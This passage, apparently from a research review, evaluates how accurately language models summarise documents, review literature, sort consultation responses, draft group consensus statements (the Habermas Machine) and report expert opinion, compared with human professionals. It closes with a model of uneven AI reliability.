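The raters also differed. Liu and colleagues accepted only 167 of 787 applicants, those whose scores on a trial set matched an expert's, and later dropped any whose scores drifted away from the others'. Agreement between their raters was high, partly because they had selected for it. *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* (2023) reports almost no agreement (0.044) among experts comparing summaries. It argues that a tighter procedure can produce "artificial" agreement that hides real differences in taste. Matching an expert's standards is a sensible requirement for a law firm, but the students in the 2023 study may be a better guide for someone skimming the news.

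The newer design therefore shows that careful readers get more from human summaries of long or specialised documents than from those that early-2026 models write in one attempt. It doesn't show why the earlier result reversed, because the raters, references, documents and models all changed together. The older finding may still hold for short news stories, which are the easiest case for a model. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, and an agent that rereads the source several times might also do so.

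### How model summaries go wrong

One common error is to claim more than the source does. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts behind them. They checked whether the summaries turned a result about a study's participants into a claim about a whole category of people, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. In one case, the source reported that a diabetes drug, at two specified doses, had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in a trial of young people. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for young people with the disease.

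Of the 100 medical abstracts they used, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. When asked simply to summarise them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 31 summaries with such a conclusion, DeepSeek 46, ChatGPT-4o 65 and Llama 3.3 89. The human-written summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which summarises medical research for doctors, did not differ significantly from the original articles in how often they drew broad conclusions, whereas the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek.

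Instructing models not to introduce inaccuracies often increased the number of broad conclusions in their summaries. DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87 and ChatGPT-4o's from 65 to 80, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that models draw broad conclusions partly because they are trained on people's ratings, and raters may prefer a confident, widely applicable answer to a hedged one. The odds of a broad conclusion were also 76% lower at a sampling temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

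These figures count departures from the source's wording, some of which are harmless. A summary that says surgery "is associated" with fewer cancers, when the abstract said "was associated", will rarely mislead a doctor, but one that turns a result into a recommendation can. The newest models in the test date from early 2025, but the concern remains. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compares how laypeople, scientists and models interpret statements without a quantity such as "most" or "40%", and warns that chatbots may summarise findings more broadly than the scientists who produced them would accept.

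Models also add claims that have no basis in the source. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 clinical trials, with separate versions for doctors, patients and those who pay for treatment. The instructions told the models to use only the trial record and to admit when information was missing. One annotator scored 51 of the summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (clear violation) to 3 (no violation). Unsupported claims were the worst problem, with an average score of 1.55, which means that at least 23 of the 51 summaries received the lowest score. The accuracy of the numbers averaged 2.29.

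This looks much worse than another result that Williams cites, in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from clinical summaries and found invented content in 1.47% of them. Part of the difference comes from counting errors per sentence. If errors were independent, a ten-sentence summary would contain at least one about 14% of the time, and a hundred sentences would contain at least one 77% of the time. The rest probably reflects a stricter standard for what counts as supported, but with only one annotator, nobody can tell how strict. The clinicians judged 44% of the inventions serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

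Williams also tried giving the models published research related to each trial. A small program scored each summary by estimating how likely the trial record was to imply each sentence. The extra material raised the average score by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The change was statistically significant because there were 1,800 pairs of summaries to compare, but a reader wouldn't notice it.

Some errors are small and easy to believe. Liu and colleagues asked the five models to write an abstract of the team's own unpublished paper, and every abstract contained at least one mistake. Claude replaced Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement the researchers had used, with the better-known Cohen's kappa. Gemini changed FaStFact, the name of a checking tool, to "FactCheck". Both models replaced an unusual term with a familiar one, much as GPT-4 decoded rare ciphers into likely sentences.

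Omissions are the hardest errors to catch because nothing in a summary shows that something is missing. The models' lower informativeness scores mostly reflect omissions. Having a model check its own draft may cause more of them. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models in the revision test sometimes deleted content they were unsure of. A summary of the contract could lose the notice clause this way and still pass a check of every remaining sentence.

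### From one document to many

The lawyer's memo draws on thirty court decisions, and somebody has to find them first. Systems that write literature reviews, including the "deep research" products that AI companies sell, go through roughly the same steps: search for sources, select the relevant ones, extract what matters from each, write a combined account, and attach a citation to each claim. (The policy analyst's consultation responses need different handling, because the number of people who hold each view matters too.)

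An error at one step carries through to the rest, and a source that the search misses cannot appear in the review. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026), a system that read the paper it was working on and repeatedly followed up the references found about ten times as much of the relevant literature as a keyword search did. The paper also questions the usual test of such systems, which compares their sources with those a human author cited. A language model acting as judge rated only 51% of the human citations as at least moderately relevant to the topic, against 86% to 88% for the best automatic selections. Authors also cite work for reasons other than its topic, so their reference lists are a poor standard for judging a search. But there is good reason to be wary of language models as judges in this field.

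Citations were once the most obvious weakness. A model without a search tool produces references from memory, as it does other text. According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'*, GPT-4 and similar models invented citations in 78% to 90% of cases. A system that cites only documents it has retrieved mostly avoids this, but it can still cite a real paper for a claim the paper does not support.

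OpenScholar, a system of this kind from the research institute Ai2 (*Now in Nature*, 2026), produced the best-known result in favour of machines. In the preprint, *OpenScholar* (2024), experts compared its answers to research questions with 108 answers by other experts. They preferred OpenScholar's answers 51% of the time when it ran on its own small model and 70% of the time when it also used GPT-4o. They preferred those of GPT-4o without search 31% of the time. Times Higher Education reported that the human answers averaged 424 words, while those from the two versions of OpenScholar averaged 706 and 1,447. The researchers credited OpenScholar's win to greater breadth and depth, which are easier to achieve with more words. According to Nature Asia (2026), they also said such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

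People did much better in *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent test. In it, 105 researchers with experience of writing AI papers compared pairs of anonymous literature reviews on topics from their own area, making about 3,000 judgements. Some of the reviews were by people and some by nine AI systems. When a human review was compared with an AI one and there was a clear winner, the AI review won 208 of 904 times (23%).

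Zhao and colleagues converted the judgements into ratings like those of chess players, in which the gap between two ratings gives the expected share of wins. If the gap is d points, the lower-rated side should win

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

of the time. The table applies this formula to GPT-5.2, the best system overall.

| What the researchers compared | Human rating | GPT-5.2 rating | Expected wins for GPT-5.2 |
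|---|---|---|---|
| Support for claims | 1,566 | 1,537 | 46% |
| Coverage of the literature | 1,787 | 1,633 | 29% |
| Structure of the review | 1,503 | 1,322 | 26% |
| Suggestions for further research | 1,522 | 1,273 | 19% |

GPT-5.2 was nearly as good as people at supporting its claims with citations. It did worst at organising the field into a structure and at suggesting what to study next, the two tasks that require a view of the whole literature. The figures for citation support and for suggestions are the least reliable, because pairs of experts agreed on each of those questions only 56% of the time, compared with 64% on structure and 83% on coverage. The systems that could search used about 15 times as many tokens as plain language models and got much better ratings, but they still did not match people.

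The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differ. OpenScholar answered specific questions, for which a longer answer that covers more ground is often more useful. Someone reviewing a whole field has to decide how its parts relate, and adding papers doesn't help with that. The lawyer's memo is closer to an answer to a specific question, but its central paragraph, on where the courts disagree, needs the same kind of organisation as a review.

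Expert judgements are expensive, so developers often use a language model as the judge. When Zhao and colleagues gave 500 of the comparisons to a Qwen model, it rated the human reviews below those of seven of the nine systems. It agreed with the experts on overall usefulness 61% of the time and with another company's model 75% of the time, so the models share some preferences that the experts do not. Showing the judge examples of the experts' decisions brought its ranking of the systems much closer to theirs. By contrast, the model judges that Liu and colleagues used favoured human summaries in 70% to 95% of comparisons. These judges were newer and could read the source documents, and the researchers excluded each model's verdicts on its own summaries.

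### Ten headache specialists

The closest test to a professional's own work comes from medicine. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten doctors with an average of 21.9 years' experience each wrote 200 to 300 words, with references, on a clinical question such as the treatment options for cluster headache. Anthropic's Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 answered the same ten questions.

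The models ran in a pipeline that a headache specialist had helped tune on three other questions. A model turned the question into a search query for PubMed, the main database of medical research, and the software retrieved abstracts. The model then picked out the relevant abstracts, summarised each and combined the summaries into a short answer with citations.

Each specialist then judged all four summaries for five questions other than the one they had written about, without knowing who had written each summary. For correctness, completeness and conciseness, a summary started at 10 and lost a point for each flaw. The specialists rated usefulness directly on a scale from 1 to 10. The work took more than 120 hours and produced 50 sets of ratings.

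| Average score | Specialists | Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9.14 | 9.12 | 8.16 | 8.56 |
| Completeness | 8.86 | 8.40 | 8.26 | 7.86 |
| Conciseness | 9.52 | 9.52 | 8.76 | 8.48 |
| Usefulness | 8.14 | 7.34 | 6.60 | 6.12 |

Sonnet matched the specialists on correctness and conciseness, and none of its differences from them was statistically significant. But with only ten questions, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. The 0.8-point gap in usefulness narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.057). The judges also named the specialist's summary the best of the four in 26 of 50 cases, about twice as often as expected by chance.

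The judges identified the human summary 64% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Their comments describe a difference that counting flaws doesn't capture. They praised summaries that interpreted the evidence for a doctor, anticipated questions that would come up in clinic and said when it was too early to draw a conclusion. They criticised others for listing facts one after another. But one judge who correctly picked out the human summary thought that GPT-4o's was perhaps more useful, because it gave the range of doses.

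Some of the complaints arose because the pipeline used only abstracts. Judges wanted details from the body of the papers and disliked sentences that stayed too close to the abstracts. Giving the same model the full papers could fix this. The summaries also date from early 2025, and better models have appeared since. Other complaints would be harder to fix, because the judges valued clinical opinions that had no reference, and a system that may write only what it can cite has to leave those out.

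## Sorting and merging many people's opinions

The policy analyst in the housing ministry needs to know which arguments people made in the consultation and roughly how many people made each one. A fluent summary of several hundred responses could get both wrong. Language models can help sort the responses by listing the themes and marking which responses mention each. They can also merge opinions by drafting a statement that a divided group might accept, or give the view that most experts hold on a question. Good answers to all these tasks are close to what most people said, which suits the models' bias towards typical answers, but views held by only a few people may disappear.

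### How the British government's tools sort responses

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, some of which receive more than 100,000 responses, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). Officials usually read a sample of the responses, agree on a list of themes, and then read the rest, marking the themes each one mentions. This last step is called theme mapping. The Incubator for AI, a team of engineers inside the government, built a tool called Consult to do much of this work with a language model. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute, which researches data science and AI, built a similar one, the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT).

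*Consult*, a record the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in May 2025, describes the steps the Consult software follows. The software first adds background to the consultation question so that it makes sense on its own. A language model, at that time OpenAI's GPT-4o, labels each response as for or against the proposal. It then goes through the responses in batches, lists the themes in each batch, merges duplicates, and rewords any theme that takes a side. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the list might include freedom of choice, clearer labelling and cheaper healthy food. Officials edit and approve the list. Finally, the model marks which approved themes each response mentions and gives a reason for each choice.

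The approval step involves real decisions. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes how Scottish officials used Consult for a consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The officials split a theme covering all legally protected characteristics into one theme per characteristic, because they knew what decisions they would have to make with the results. The process took several rounds, and they found it tiring. Looking back, they thought they should have trusted the model's first list more.

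CAT works in much the same way but repeats each step to reduce random errors. According to the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), models from Google's Gemini family read the responses several times in different random orders, and a further step merges the resulting lists of themes. Officials then read a random sample of responses and correct the list. For mapping, CAT assigns a theme to a response only if most of its models agree. Like averaging the estimates of 25 lawyers, this cancels errors that vary between passes but not a misreading that all the passes share.

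The Department for Transport had hoped to use the model's probabilities to find doubtful labels, but the model gave every label in the test a probability close to 100%, including those that human reviewers thought were wrong.

### F1 and kappa

Suppose Consult gives a response themes A and B, and a reviewer thinks it mentions A, B and C. Precision is the share of the tool's labels that the reviewer also gave, here 2/2. Recall is the share of the reviewer's labels that the tool gave, here 2/3. The F1 score combines them:

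F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × (2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8.

The score for a whole consultation is the average over all responses. F1 penalises both a tool that ticks every box, which has perfect recall but poor precision, and a tool that ticks only the most obvious theme, which has high precision but poor recall.

A simpler measure is the share of all yes-or-no decisions on which two analysts agree, but most themes don't apply to most responses, so two analysts agree most of the time just by leaving boxes empty. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, then

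κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Suppose two analysts each tick a theme at random for one response in ten. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of responses. If two careful analysts who tick it equally often agree on 93%, kappa is (0.93 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.61. That counts as substantial agreement on one common scale but only moderate on a stricter one. Kappa assumes analysts might guess when unsure, which is unrealistic for professionals, and it can be low for very rare themes even when analysts almost always agree. For this reason, the Department for Transport also reports raw agreement.

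### What the CAT tests found

The Department for Transport ran blind and live tests of CAT. In the blind tests, CAT and human analysts worked on the same responses independently. In the live tests, officials started from CAT's output on real consultations and changed whatever they disagreed with.

| | Blind tests | Live tests |
|---|---|---|
| Human-approved themes that CAT found | 75% (11 questions) | 90% (32 questions) |
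| F1 for theme mapping | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Raw agreement on mapping | 93% | 98% |
| Kappa for mapping | 0.71 | 0.91 |

In the blind tests, CAT found 124 of the 165 themes on the human lists. Half of the themes it proposed matched nothing on those lists. Some may have been real themes that the analysts missed, some too minor to list, and some invented. The department can't tell how many there were of each, because a language model did the matching.

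The blind F1 score of 0.75 measures only mapping, because CAT worked from themes that people had written. A tool that also generates its own themes can make errors at both stages. The Department for Transport cites a 2024 study by Francis and colleagues in which language models did both, and the best score was 0.45. CAT's approval step is meant to stop errors in the list of themes from reaching the mapping.

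The live scores are higher partly because the officials had CAT's answers in front of them. People who edit an existing answer tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring, and the department acknowledges this risk. When two of the department's researchers separately labelled 50 responses to one question, their agreement score was 0.77. For two other questions, one researcher labelled all the responses and the other checked a tenth of them, and the score was 0.99. The questions were different, but a gap that large suggests checking somebody's labels produces much more agreement than labelling from scratch.

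### Why Consult seemed to agree with people better than they agreed with each other

In August 2025, the Incubator for AI published the largest test of Consult, which used the Department for Work and Pensions' consultation on reforming disability and health benefits. 125 people reviewed the tool's labels for 87,738 responses. Two reviewers separately checked each of 17,000 responses in the first phase, and one reviewer checked each of the other 70,738 in the second.

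| | Identical labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Consult and one reviewer | 73% | 0.816 |
| Two reviewers | 65% | 0.710 |

In the test of Consult, reviewers saw the tool's labels already ticked and changed those they thought were wrong. Each reviewer's answer was therefore an edited version of the tool's answer, so the test does not support the Incubator for AI's conclusion that Consult's mapping was at least as good as a human process.

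Suppose Consult assigns labels A and B to a response. One reviewer adds C, and another adds D. Each reviewer's labels have an F1 score of 0.8 against Consult's but only 0.67 against the other reviewer's. Consult agrees more with each reviewer than the reviewers agree with each other because both started from its labels and made different changes.

The same thing happens with the share of identical labels. If each reviewer keeps the tool's label on 73% of responses, and they decide independently which ones to change, both keep it on only 53% (0.73 × 0.73). On the other 47%, their labels match only if they make the same change. The tool would therefore match each reviewer 73% of the time even if the reviewers matched each other little more than half the time. The reviewers actually matched each other 65% of the time, probably because both tended to accept the easy responses and sometimes made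 the same correction. But this design would produce a gap in Consult's favour for almost any tool whose labels reviewers mostly accept, so the gap is weak evidence about whether Consult labels as well as a person does.

The test also compared figures from different phases, between which experts gave further feedback on the themes. This could have a large effect on the scores. On a separate set of responses, submitted through a campaign website, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers in the first phase, and the reviewers scored 0.48 against each other. In the second phase, Consult scored 0.86 against a single reviewer. The Incubator for AI gives no reason for the increase. Reviewers in the main test also spent a median of 19 seconds per response, which leaves little time to reconsider labels that look reasonable.

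Tests in which people do their own labelling are fairer and less favourable to the tools. In DSIT's earlier test of Consult, two policy advisers each labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior colleague decided the correct answers. Consult chose the same themes as the senior colleague 62% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% for the advisers. The advisers agreed with each other only 62% of the time. They made procedural errors, such as skipping a response, in 29 of 1,200 cases, while Consult made none.

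The Department for Transport measured agreement on 8,598 responses. Kappa was 0.52 between people and 0.56 between people and CAT, but paid crowd workers did nearly all of the human labelling. On the one question where two of the department's researchers had labelled responses independently, kappa was 0.77 between the researchers and 0.60 between them and CAT. That comparison covered only 50 responses, so it is weak evidence, but it points the same way as DSIT's test. The tools labelled about as consistently as crowd workers and probably somewhat less consistently than trained analysts. GPT-4o and the Gemini models of 2025 are no longer the best available, and newer models may have closed this gap.

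Policy teams usually care more about which themes are most common than about the exact counts. In the Department for Work and Pensions test, the reviewers' changes moved each theme by half a place in the ranking on average, and no theme moved more than three places. But small changes can still alter which theme ranks first. On one question in the Scottish consultation, Consult ranked theme A first with 318 responses and theme B second with 277. After the officials' edits, B was first with 329 and A second with 250.

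### Merging opinions: the Habermas Machine

Sorting shows an official where people disagree but doesn't bring them together. Mediators try to do that by drafting a statement that all sides can accept. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested a Google DeepMind system for drafting such statements. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

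The system uses two versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, that the researchers trained further on people's ratings and rankings of statements. A typical session had five participants and followed these steps:

1. Each person privately writes a short paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. The first model writes many different candidate statements for the group.
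3. The second model uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the winning candidates.
5. The participants rank these statements themselves. The same voting rule picks a winner, and each person writes a criticism of it.
6. The first model writes new candidates that take the criticisms into account, the prediction and voting steps run again, and the participants rank the results.
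7. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed most to people's endorsement of the statements.

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares candidates in pairs, and a candidate that would beat every other one head-to-head wins. Suppose three people want to lower the voting age and two don't, and the candidates are lowering it for all elections, lowering it for local elections only, and keeping it at 18. If all three supporters prefer the full change to the compromise, the full change beats both alternatives by three votes to two. But if one supporter likes the compromise best, that supporter and the two opponents give the compromise a 3–2 majority over the full change, and the compromise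 also beats keeping the age at 18. A single moderate member of the majority may therefore decide whether a compromise wins. Near-copies of a candidate don't split its vote under this rule, which matters when a model produces many similar statements.

To compare the system with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement their group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate group of readers found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised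 people's opinions or in whether they included the minority's view.

This is a modest win over trained amateurs, not professional mediators, and the human mediators could not revise their statements after criticism. In the experiments where participants could criticise the machine's statements, they preferred the revised version 64% to 68% of the time. To check that people did not simply favour whatever came later, the researchers showed other groups new statements that either did or did not take the criticisms into account. People ranked the ones that did higher.

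Participants' own opinions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were entirely on one side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When participants only read one another's opinions, agreement did not change. But opinions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from mediation in general rather than from AI mediation in particular.

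The same team then repeated the experiment with 200 people who matched the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. The participants met online once a week for three weeks and discussed nine questions. Agreement rose by a similar amount. On five questions, opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%. Opinion on Brexit did not shift. The researchers found no evidence that a slant in the machine's statements explained these changes.

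### Objections to merging

Some critics question whether consensus is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, a 2026 review of the debate, reports Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. It also reports Palomo Hernández's argument that choosing the training data, what to optimise and how to combine preferences builds in a view of what deliberation is for. The choice of rule is therefore a political decision, even if an engineer makes it. The voting-age example supports this, because the compromise would win in both versions if the rule picked the statement that the least satisfied person disliked least.

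The researchers anticipated part of the first objection in 2024, writing that people may endorse a statement because it describes a fair process and sets out a settled disagreement, not because they share every view in it. On the second, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) presents the voting rule as an advantage. Because the rule is separate from the language models, a community can see it and change it, for example to give the minority more weight. An ordinary chatbot that merges opinions makes the same kind of choice, but nobody can see or adjust it. This is a good reply for the voting but a weaker one for the predicted rankings, which may be less accurate for people who write in a dialect or struggle to explain their views. The 2026 paper suggests showing participants the predictions so they can correct them.

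Others worry about what people lose when they don't talk to each other. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments never spoke to one another, which protected them from social pressure but gave them no opportunity to build trust. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say nobody yet knows whether people need trust to stand by an agreement later. People may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) discusses an experiment in which participants were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They did not see any of the statements such a system writes, so the experiment measured their expectations.

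The largest uncertainty is whether the system would work at scale. Its main attraction is that it could merge the views of thousands of people, but the researchers tested groups of up to five. Optimising for approval in a large, varied group might produce short, bland statements that nobody objects to. It would also be hard to check whether a statement reflected 1,000 people's paragraphs. Tessler and colleagues propose splitting 1,000 people into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then merging the tables' statements in stages. People could inspect the statement at each stage. It is still unclear whether this would work.

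The system also does not check facts, so if the participants' opinions are ill-informed, the statement may be too. Citizens' assemblies usually deal with this by hearing from experts first, but the experiments left that stage out.

### Stating what experts think

Language models could supply some of that expert opinion. If the housing analyst wants to know whether economists think rent control works, the useful answer is the majority view and how many disagree. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek on this kind of question. It used 885 propositions that the Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets had put to panels of leading economists since 2011. The panels' 179 members had given 45,983 answers on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

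The researchers told each model that it was an expert academic economist and asked it to pick one of the five options. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the economists' most common answer. Gemini 3.0 Flash was correct 64.6% of the time, GPT-5.2 63.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 58.9% and Grok 4.1 45.2%. Most errors were small. Claude, for example, was within one point on the scale 96.6% of the time.

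A score of 64.6% is higher than that of the economists themselves, who matched their panel's most common answer only 52.4% of the time. Thirteen of the 15 models did better than the economists, as Cunningham's argument about imitation predicts. The models are not necessarily better economists, because the consensus may be wrong.

The models were less accurate when the economists disagreed. Gürdal and Torul measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the economists' votes. For each half-point increase, the models' average distance from the most common answer rose by about 0.2 points. The models also did worse on recent questions, but about three-quarters of that trend disappeared after the researchers adjusted for disagreement and for the share of economists who chose "uncertain".

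Gürdal and Torul conclude that the models' apparent expertise is often an illusion that depends on how much their training data covers a question. The fall in the models' accuracy when economists disagree does not show this by itself. When economists split 40/35/25, the most common answer leads only narrowly, and a competent economist would often miss it too. They acknowledge that their measure mixes agreement with the largest group and being correct.

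A better test of memorisation is whether a model does worse on questions that economists answered after its training data ended. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average error rose by 0.21 points at that date, but Claude 3 Haiku's did not rise. Both models are old, and the contradictory results leave the question open.

The stronger finding is that the models do not reflect how divided the experts are. For every pair of models and every pair of economists with enough questions in common, the researchers counted how often the two gave the same answer.

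| Share of identical answers | Questions on which economists agreed most | Questions on which economists disagreed most |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of models | 79.6% | 61.0% |
| Pairs of economists | 46.5% | 31.2% |

Over all the questions, models from different companies agreed 69.2% of the time, almost as often as models from the same company (70.8%). Asking five chatbots about rent control is therefore much less informative than asking five economists.

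The models also stated more confidence than the economists, averaging 7.5 out of 10 against 5.8, although they almost never chose "strongly agree". On divisive questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered its confidence the most, and Grok 4.1 hardly lowered its confidence. Even so, stated confidence matched accuracy better for 13 of the 15 models than for the economists, mainly because the models did well on questions with a clear consensus, which dominate the average.

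Some of the results probably depend on the setup. Gürdal and Torul ran the models at a temperature of 0, which makes each model give its most probable answer every time, and did not turn on optional reasoning. They also asked for one opinion, not a description of the debate, so a model that answered "agree" had little opportunity to add that a third of economists disagree, even if it could have.

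### What happens to minority views

A consultation differs from an opinion poll because its respondents choose to take part and because a single response can matter more than a thousand others. For example, a fire engineer might point out that a proposed housing rule would block an escape route. A tool that sorts the common themes perfectly could still miss that response.

The Scottish test is the best evidence that Consult can miss such responses. Both Consult and the reviewers could mark a response as "Other" if it made a point that was not on the list of themes. The reviewers did this 793 times and Consult 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed the label "No reason given", so Consult had recorded an unlisted reason as no reason. Makinson and colleagues note that some of the 793 were reviewers' mistakes or a way to mark a negative response.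 Reviewers also thought that most of the missing themes had appeared on the model's original long list. If so, those themes were lost when the model and the officials shortened the list.

In the later test for the Department for Work and Pensions, reviewers marked only 4.5% of responses as "None of the above", so the approved list covered most of what people said. But when the Incubator for AI checked the rankings, it left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses, because small changes in how often a rare theme appears can move it many places. The check therefore gives no information about rare views.

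CAT looks for rare themes separately and calls them "golden insights". In the live tests, officials kept about 90% of these with at most minor changes, but they were editing CAT's list. The blind tests did not score rare themes separately. The Department for Transport also relies on officials to notice missing themes when they read a random sample. In its example, reading 120 of 5,000 responses gives about a 95% chance of seeing all 15 main themes, assuming that each appears in at least 5% of responses. But a view held by 25 of the 5,000 people has about a 55% chance of not appearing in that sample (0.995^120).

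A tool might also misread the way people in some minority groups write, even if their views are common, but the evidence here is more encouraging. Consult's F1 score was 0.819 for people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 for those who did not. In a test on 3,612 responses, CAT's accuracy did not differ much by age, education, ethnicity or first language. However, the people in CAT's test were paid online workers, who probably write more fluently than many people who respond to a consultation.

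The Habermas Machine gave minority opinions a fair amount of weight. The researchers used software to place each opinion and each group statement on a line between the two sides of a question. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in those written after the round of criticism. The criticism step therefore seems to protect minorities, which is a reason to keep it in any simpler version. The majority still grew more often than the minority, in 29% to 32% of rounds compared with 20% to 26%. The measure also covers only how far a statement leans to one side, so if someone agrees with the majority for an unusual reason, that reason may be left out without affecting the score.

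Larger groups would probably make this worse. If 50 people out of 1,000 hold a view and sit at random among the proposed tables of ten, about 60 of the 100 tables will have nobody who holds it, and most of the others will have only one person to defend it. The view would have to survive the vote at those tables and then the merging of their statements with those of the other tables.

Other systems avoid this by not producing a single statement. *Habermolt* (2026) describes two of them. On Pol.is, people vote on one another's comments and the system groups those who vote alike, so a minority shows up as a separate group. The system by Fish and colleagues selects several statements, giving each viewpoint space in proportion to the number of people who hold it. A ministry that wants to understand a disagreement rather than end it will probably learn more from these systems.

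Experts who hold minority views are represented worst when a model gives only one answer. Gürdal and Torul found that all 15 models were less likely to agree with more confident economists, with each extra point of confidence on the ten-point scale lowering the chance of a match by 1.85 percentage points on average. The most confident economists often held minority positions, so a model that gives the majority answer will tend to disagree with them. Thirteen of the models also agreed slightly more often with Nobel laureates than with other economists on the same question, and all 15 matched American panels more often than European ones. These differences were only a few percentage points, but they were in the same direction for most models, so asking a second model would not correct them.

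The analyst can get the other side by asking the model for the best argument for rent control and the number of economists who accept it. This helps only if the analyst already suspects that experts disagree.

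## Uneven reliability and the cost of checking

If the housing analyst knew in advance which questions a model would answer badly, the model's mistakes would do little harm, because the analyst could take those questions to an economist. The analyst can't learn this from published scores. A model that answers 95% of legal research questions correctly may be much more likely to be wrong on some questions than on others. For example, if one question in ten is unusual, the model could get that score by being wrong on 1% of ordinary questions and 41% of unusual ones. A lawyer who assumes a 5% risk on every question would then check the ordinary answers too much and the unusual ones far too little.

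Uneven reliability, or jaggedness, means high accuracy on some tasks and failure on others that look similar. The similarity makes this a practical problem, because the importer's dispute may look routine to the lawyer but depend on a clause that courts have rarely discussed.

### Gans's model

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) treats uneven reliability as a lack of information. Users care about accuracy on the task in front of them, but usually see only the average. In the model, every task is a point on a line, with similar tasks close together, and the correct answer to each task is a number. The AI has the correct answers at some points and estimates the rest by interpolating along a straight line between the nearest known points on either side. If a ten-day delay entitles an importer to $40,000 and a thirty-day delay to $80,000, and the AI has no answers in between,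 its best estimate for a twenty-day delay is $60,000.

The true answer may stray from that line. Gans assumes that it wanders at random, so the answers to two tasks tend to differ more the further apart the tasks are. For a task x in the gap between known points a and b, the variance of the error (its average squared size) is then

(x − a)(b − x)/(b − a).

The error variance is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. Its average over the gap is a sixth of the length. In the middle of a gap of length 8, the variance is 2, compared with 0.5 for a gap of length 2.

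The payoff from using the AI's answer is

1 − (error variance)/q,

and the payoff from doing without it is 0. The number q is therefore the largest error variance at which the answer is still worth using. It is high when mistakes are cheap or easy to spot, as in brainstorming, and low when they are expensive, as in a damages figure for a court.

Gans illustrates the trouble with averages using a bridge whose pylons are the known points. Spans of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate, so an engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But somebody walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under their feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If the walker will accept an average of 6 metres at most, the bridge is acceptable by the engineer's average but not by the walker's. A benchmark with one question from each area of work has the same flaw,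 because the areas the model knows worst may cover much more of the work.

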